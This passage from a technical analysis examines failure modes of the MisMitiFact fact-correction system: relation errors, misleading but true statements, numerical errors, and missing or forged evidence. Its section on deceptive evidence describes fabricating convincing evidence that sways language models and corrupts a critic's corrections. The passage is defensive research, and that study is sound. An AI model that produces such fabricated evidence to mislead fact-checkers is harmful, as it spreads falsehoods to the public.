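MisMitiFact's number and entity critics mainly cover the first row, which includes wrong dates. Between 44 and 57 percent of the errors fall outside it. (Mishra and colleagues' introduction says that other types make up over 60 percent, which doesn't match their own breakdown.)

These shares are only a rough guide. The models are from 2023 and answered without a supplied document, so they had more opportunity to make things up than MisMitiFact's generator has. The error types are also hard to tell apart, since two annotators agreed on the exact type only 60.3 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues later merged the last three types because those types lacked clear definitions.

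Newer collections still describe many of the same errors. *HalluTruthQA-4K* has categories for wrong roles, wrong causes and invented events. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) categorises the errors that detectors miss, including unsupported details, overgeneralisations and plausible information attached to the wrong source or entity.

A relation error can pass all three of MisMitiFact's critics. "Most homeless people in Australia sleep rough" contains no number, names the right country and is on topic, but the true share is about 6 percent. The critique template also doesn't fit invented details, because it always requires a replacement and there may be no correct one.

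FAVA's results suggest that some of these error types are hard to detect. It scored 54.5 and 57.3 for entity errors on two sets of answers, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. For invented content, it scored 16.7 on one set and 52.2 on the other. Mishra and colleagues explain that confirming an invention can require searching many documents, while FAVA received only five. MisMitiFact's task is easier because it only has to check the supplied evidence.

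A fourth critic could be trained to find wrong relations, using errors written by a language model. This may work better in some languages than in others. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), attempts to insert relation errors into Turkish and Hindi texts often produced ungrammatical sentences, which had to be set aside. The English and Arabic data had a good balance of error types. It would take less work to test every sentence with a general fact-checker and delete what the evidence doesn't support.

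### True statements that mislead

A reply can contain only true statements and still give a false impression. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) gives the example "I have never lost a game of chess", which is true of anyone who has never played. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) calls such statements misleading because readers infer something false or unsupported from correct content.

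The order in which a reply presents events can also mislead. Suppose a man fell ill on Monday and received a vaccine on Tuesday. A reply that mentions the vaccine first suggests that it made him ill, even though both facts are correct.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test called MontageLie from such reorderings. They split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events and had GPT-4o-mini write them up as new stories. They then measured how often a checker gives a correct summary a higher score than a shuffled one, where guessing would achieve 50 percent:

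| Checker | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole text | 64.2 |
| AlignScore, checking sentence by sentence | 56.6 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini, checking fact by fact | 50.5 |

A reply can be misleading even if each fact in it is true, for example when it puts events in the wrong order. FActScore did no better than guessing on such replies because it checks each fact separately. Xu and colleagues use FActScore as one of their five measures for grading MisMitiFact, so neither the critics nor that score is likely to catch these errors. Zheng and colleagues built a checker that also compares the order of events. It improved on the fact-by-fact methods by more than 8 percent but still misses many errors.

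MontageLie probably exaggerates the danger for counter-responses, because its summaries average 259 words and contain deliberate distortions, while a short reply describes few events. Omitted context is a more likely problem, as in the revised homelessness reply, where the share of men given is not for people sleeping rough.

The topic critic might flag an irrelevant figure, but it scored low on social-media claims, so it is not a reliable safeguard. A person should still read replies on sensitive subjects before they go out.

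### Numbers that require calculation

A critique model that has learned to look for matching values may flag correct numbers as errors because they don't appear in the evidence. For example, a reply might give the share of homeless Australians who sleep rough as about 6 percent, calculated by dividing 7,636 by 122,494. It might also round 7,636 to 7,600, or convert 0.03 milligrams of a vaccine to 30 micrograms.

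Tan and colleagues tested small models on text with many calculations. They took answers from FinQA and TAT-QA, two sets of questions about financial reports, inserted six types of errors, and trained models to mark and correct them. The table shows how well the models found numerical errors and how well they distinguished texts with errors from texts without them. F1 combines precision, the share of reported errors that are real, with recall, the share of real errors that the model reports.

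| Model | Parameters | Precision, numerical | Recall, numerical | F1, numerical | F1, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 4 billion | 50.0 | 46.6 | 48.2 | 89.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, fine-tuned | 4 billion | 46.6 | 56.7 | 51.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 14 billion | 62.7 | 53.3 | 57.7 | 91.1 |
| Phi-4, fine-tuned | 14 billion | 94.2 | 79.0 | 86.0 | 97.5 |
| o3, not fine-tuned | not public | 37.2 | 87.1 | 52.2 | 90.3 |

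The small models were good at detecting that something was wrong but poor at identifying numerical errors. Even Phi-4 missed about a fifth of them. Phi-4-mini's score on numerical errors rose from 29.1 with 8,000 training examples to 51.1 with 36,000. MisMitiFact's critics are less than a fifth the size of the smallest models in the table.

The scores are low partly because a model gets no credit if it reports a wrong amount as a wrong date. Phi-4-mini still corrected many errors of all types. Its edits raised the share of statements that GPT-4 Turbo judged to be supported from 40.1 to 78.4 percent. The test does not isolate arithmetic, because a model can undo some of the inserted errors by copying a figure from the report. Tan and colleagues work for a company, Pegasi AI. Their paper confuses o3 with GPT-4o, a different OpenAI model, which makes the last row hard to interpret.

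The training in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* covers single quantities written in digits or words. According to the paper, the gains may not extend to unit conversions, date arithmetic, compound quantities or tables.

Ordinary code can handle rounding as well as arithmetic, by rounding each number in the evidence to as many digits as the draft shows and looking for a match. For a calculation, the critic has to name the numbers to use. If a program tried every division instead, 23 numbers would give it 506 to try, and some would match a wrong figure by chance. The survey of formal methods describes a stricter system for financial claims, VeriFin, which passes the arithmetic to a logic solver. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while competing systems accepted between 6 and 92.

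### Missing and deceptive evidence

A critic can only be as good as its evidence. Chen and colleagues examined 20 texts that still had low attribution after PURR had edited them, and traced each failure to its source:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The search queries didn't cover the text | 35% | no query asked when the last episode of a television season aired |
| The search missed the best evidence | 45% | the results left out the passage naming the actress who voiced a character |
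| The editor made a mistake | 5% | the caesarean section by Sims |
| Other | 15% | the text didn't say which song it was about |

Problems with finding evidence caused 16 of these 20 failures, and the editor caused one. With so few cases, the editor's true share could be as high as a quarter. Chen and colleagues also looked only at texts with low attribution. This excluded wrong edits like the one in the orca text, which scored 0.77 after editing. The analysis shows that search is a major problem, but it underestimates the editor's mistakes.

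Mishra and colleagues found that their editor, FAVA, improved factual accuracy more when it had better evidence. Biographies by a small model scored 42.5 for factual accuracy before editing. FAVA raised this to 44.2 with one retrieved document, 47.0 with five, and 50.1 when the evidence included an introductory paragraph about the right person.

Xu and colleagues did not have to search for evidence in PUBHEALTH because journalists had already gathered it. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) argues that a new false claim may have no such evidence. The paper lists phrases in search results, such as "falsely" and the names of fact-checking sites, that suggest somebody has already dealt with the claim. A system that does well with such results may do much worse on a new rumour.

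The evidence may also be false. Xu and colleagues leave noisy evidence to future work, and MisMitiFact has no step for checking whether a source is accurate. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how fabricated evidence affects language models. GPT-4.1 wrote false claims and supporting evidence, checked for conflicts with well-known facts, and rewrote the evidence to remove them. Seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5.

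The fabricated evidence raised the ratings by 93.0 percent on average. For the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 to 3.91, while evidence from a simpler method left it at 1.72. A higher rating can be reasonable when all the available evidence supports a claim, and experts judged 89.5 percent of the fabricated evidence credible. Still, the result shows that a strong generator can't be relied on to recognise convincing fabricated evidence.

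Forged evidence could affect MisMitiFact more directly, because its critics learn to treat the evidence as correct. Suppose a draft correctly gives the number of people sleeping rough as 7,636, but a forged report puts it at 76,000. The number critic could write "7,636 is not correct, the correct number is 76,000" and introduce an error into the reply. The revised reply would then score well on faithfulness and FActScore, since both measure agreement with the evidence.

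Wan and colleagues reduced the effect by first having another model infer the purpose of the evidence and issue a warning. The generator could use such a warning, but T5 critics would need new training to use it. A platform would be safer if it used a fixed list of trusted sources and required a second, independent source for any number a critic inserts.

### Signs and remedies

"Measured" in the table means that researchers have observed the failure in another system, and "inferred" means that it follows from MisMitiFact's design.

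| Failure | Basis | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement belongs to something else | measured in PURR | the evidence contains several similar values | train on similar values; check the corrected sentence |
| Critique doesn't show which value is wrong | inferred | the value occurs more than once in the draft | quote the words around it |
| Critic "corrects" a quoted falsehood | measured in classifiers, inferred for critics | the value also occurs in the claim | train on quoted claims; warn the generator |
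| A second error survives | inferred | the critics object to the revised text | train on several errors; repeat the check |
| Two corrections conflict | inferred | two critiques concern the same sentence | apply one, then check again |
| Wrong relation or invented detail | measured in answers without a supplied document | a general fact-checker rejects the sentence | add a relation critic; allow deletion |
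| True statements mislead | measured in artificial stories | the order or the group differs from the evidence | compare order and groups; have a person read the reply |
| Critic misjudges a calculated number | measured in financial text with inserted errors | the number doesn't occur in the evidence | let code do the calculation |
| Evidence is missing | measured in PURR | no passage addresses part of the claim | search again or withhold the reply |
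| Evidence is deceptive | measured in general models | other sources disagree, or the origin is unclear | use trusted sources; require a second one |
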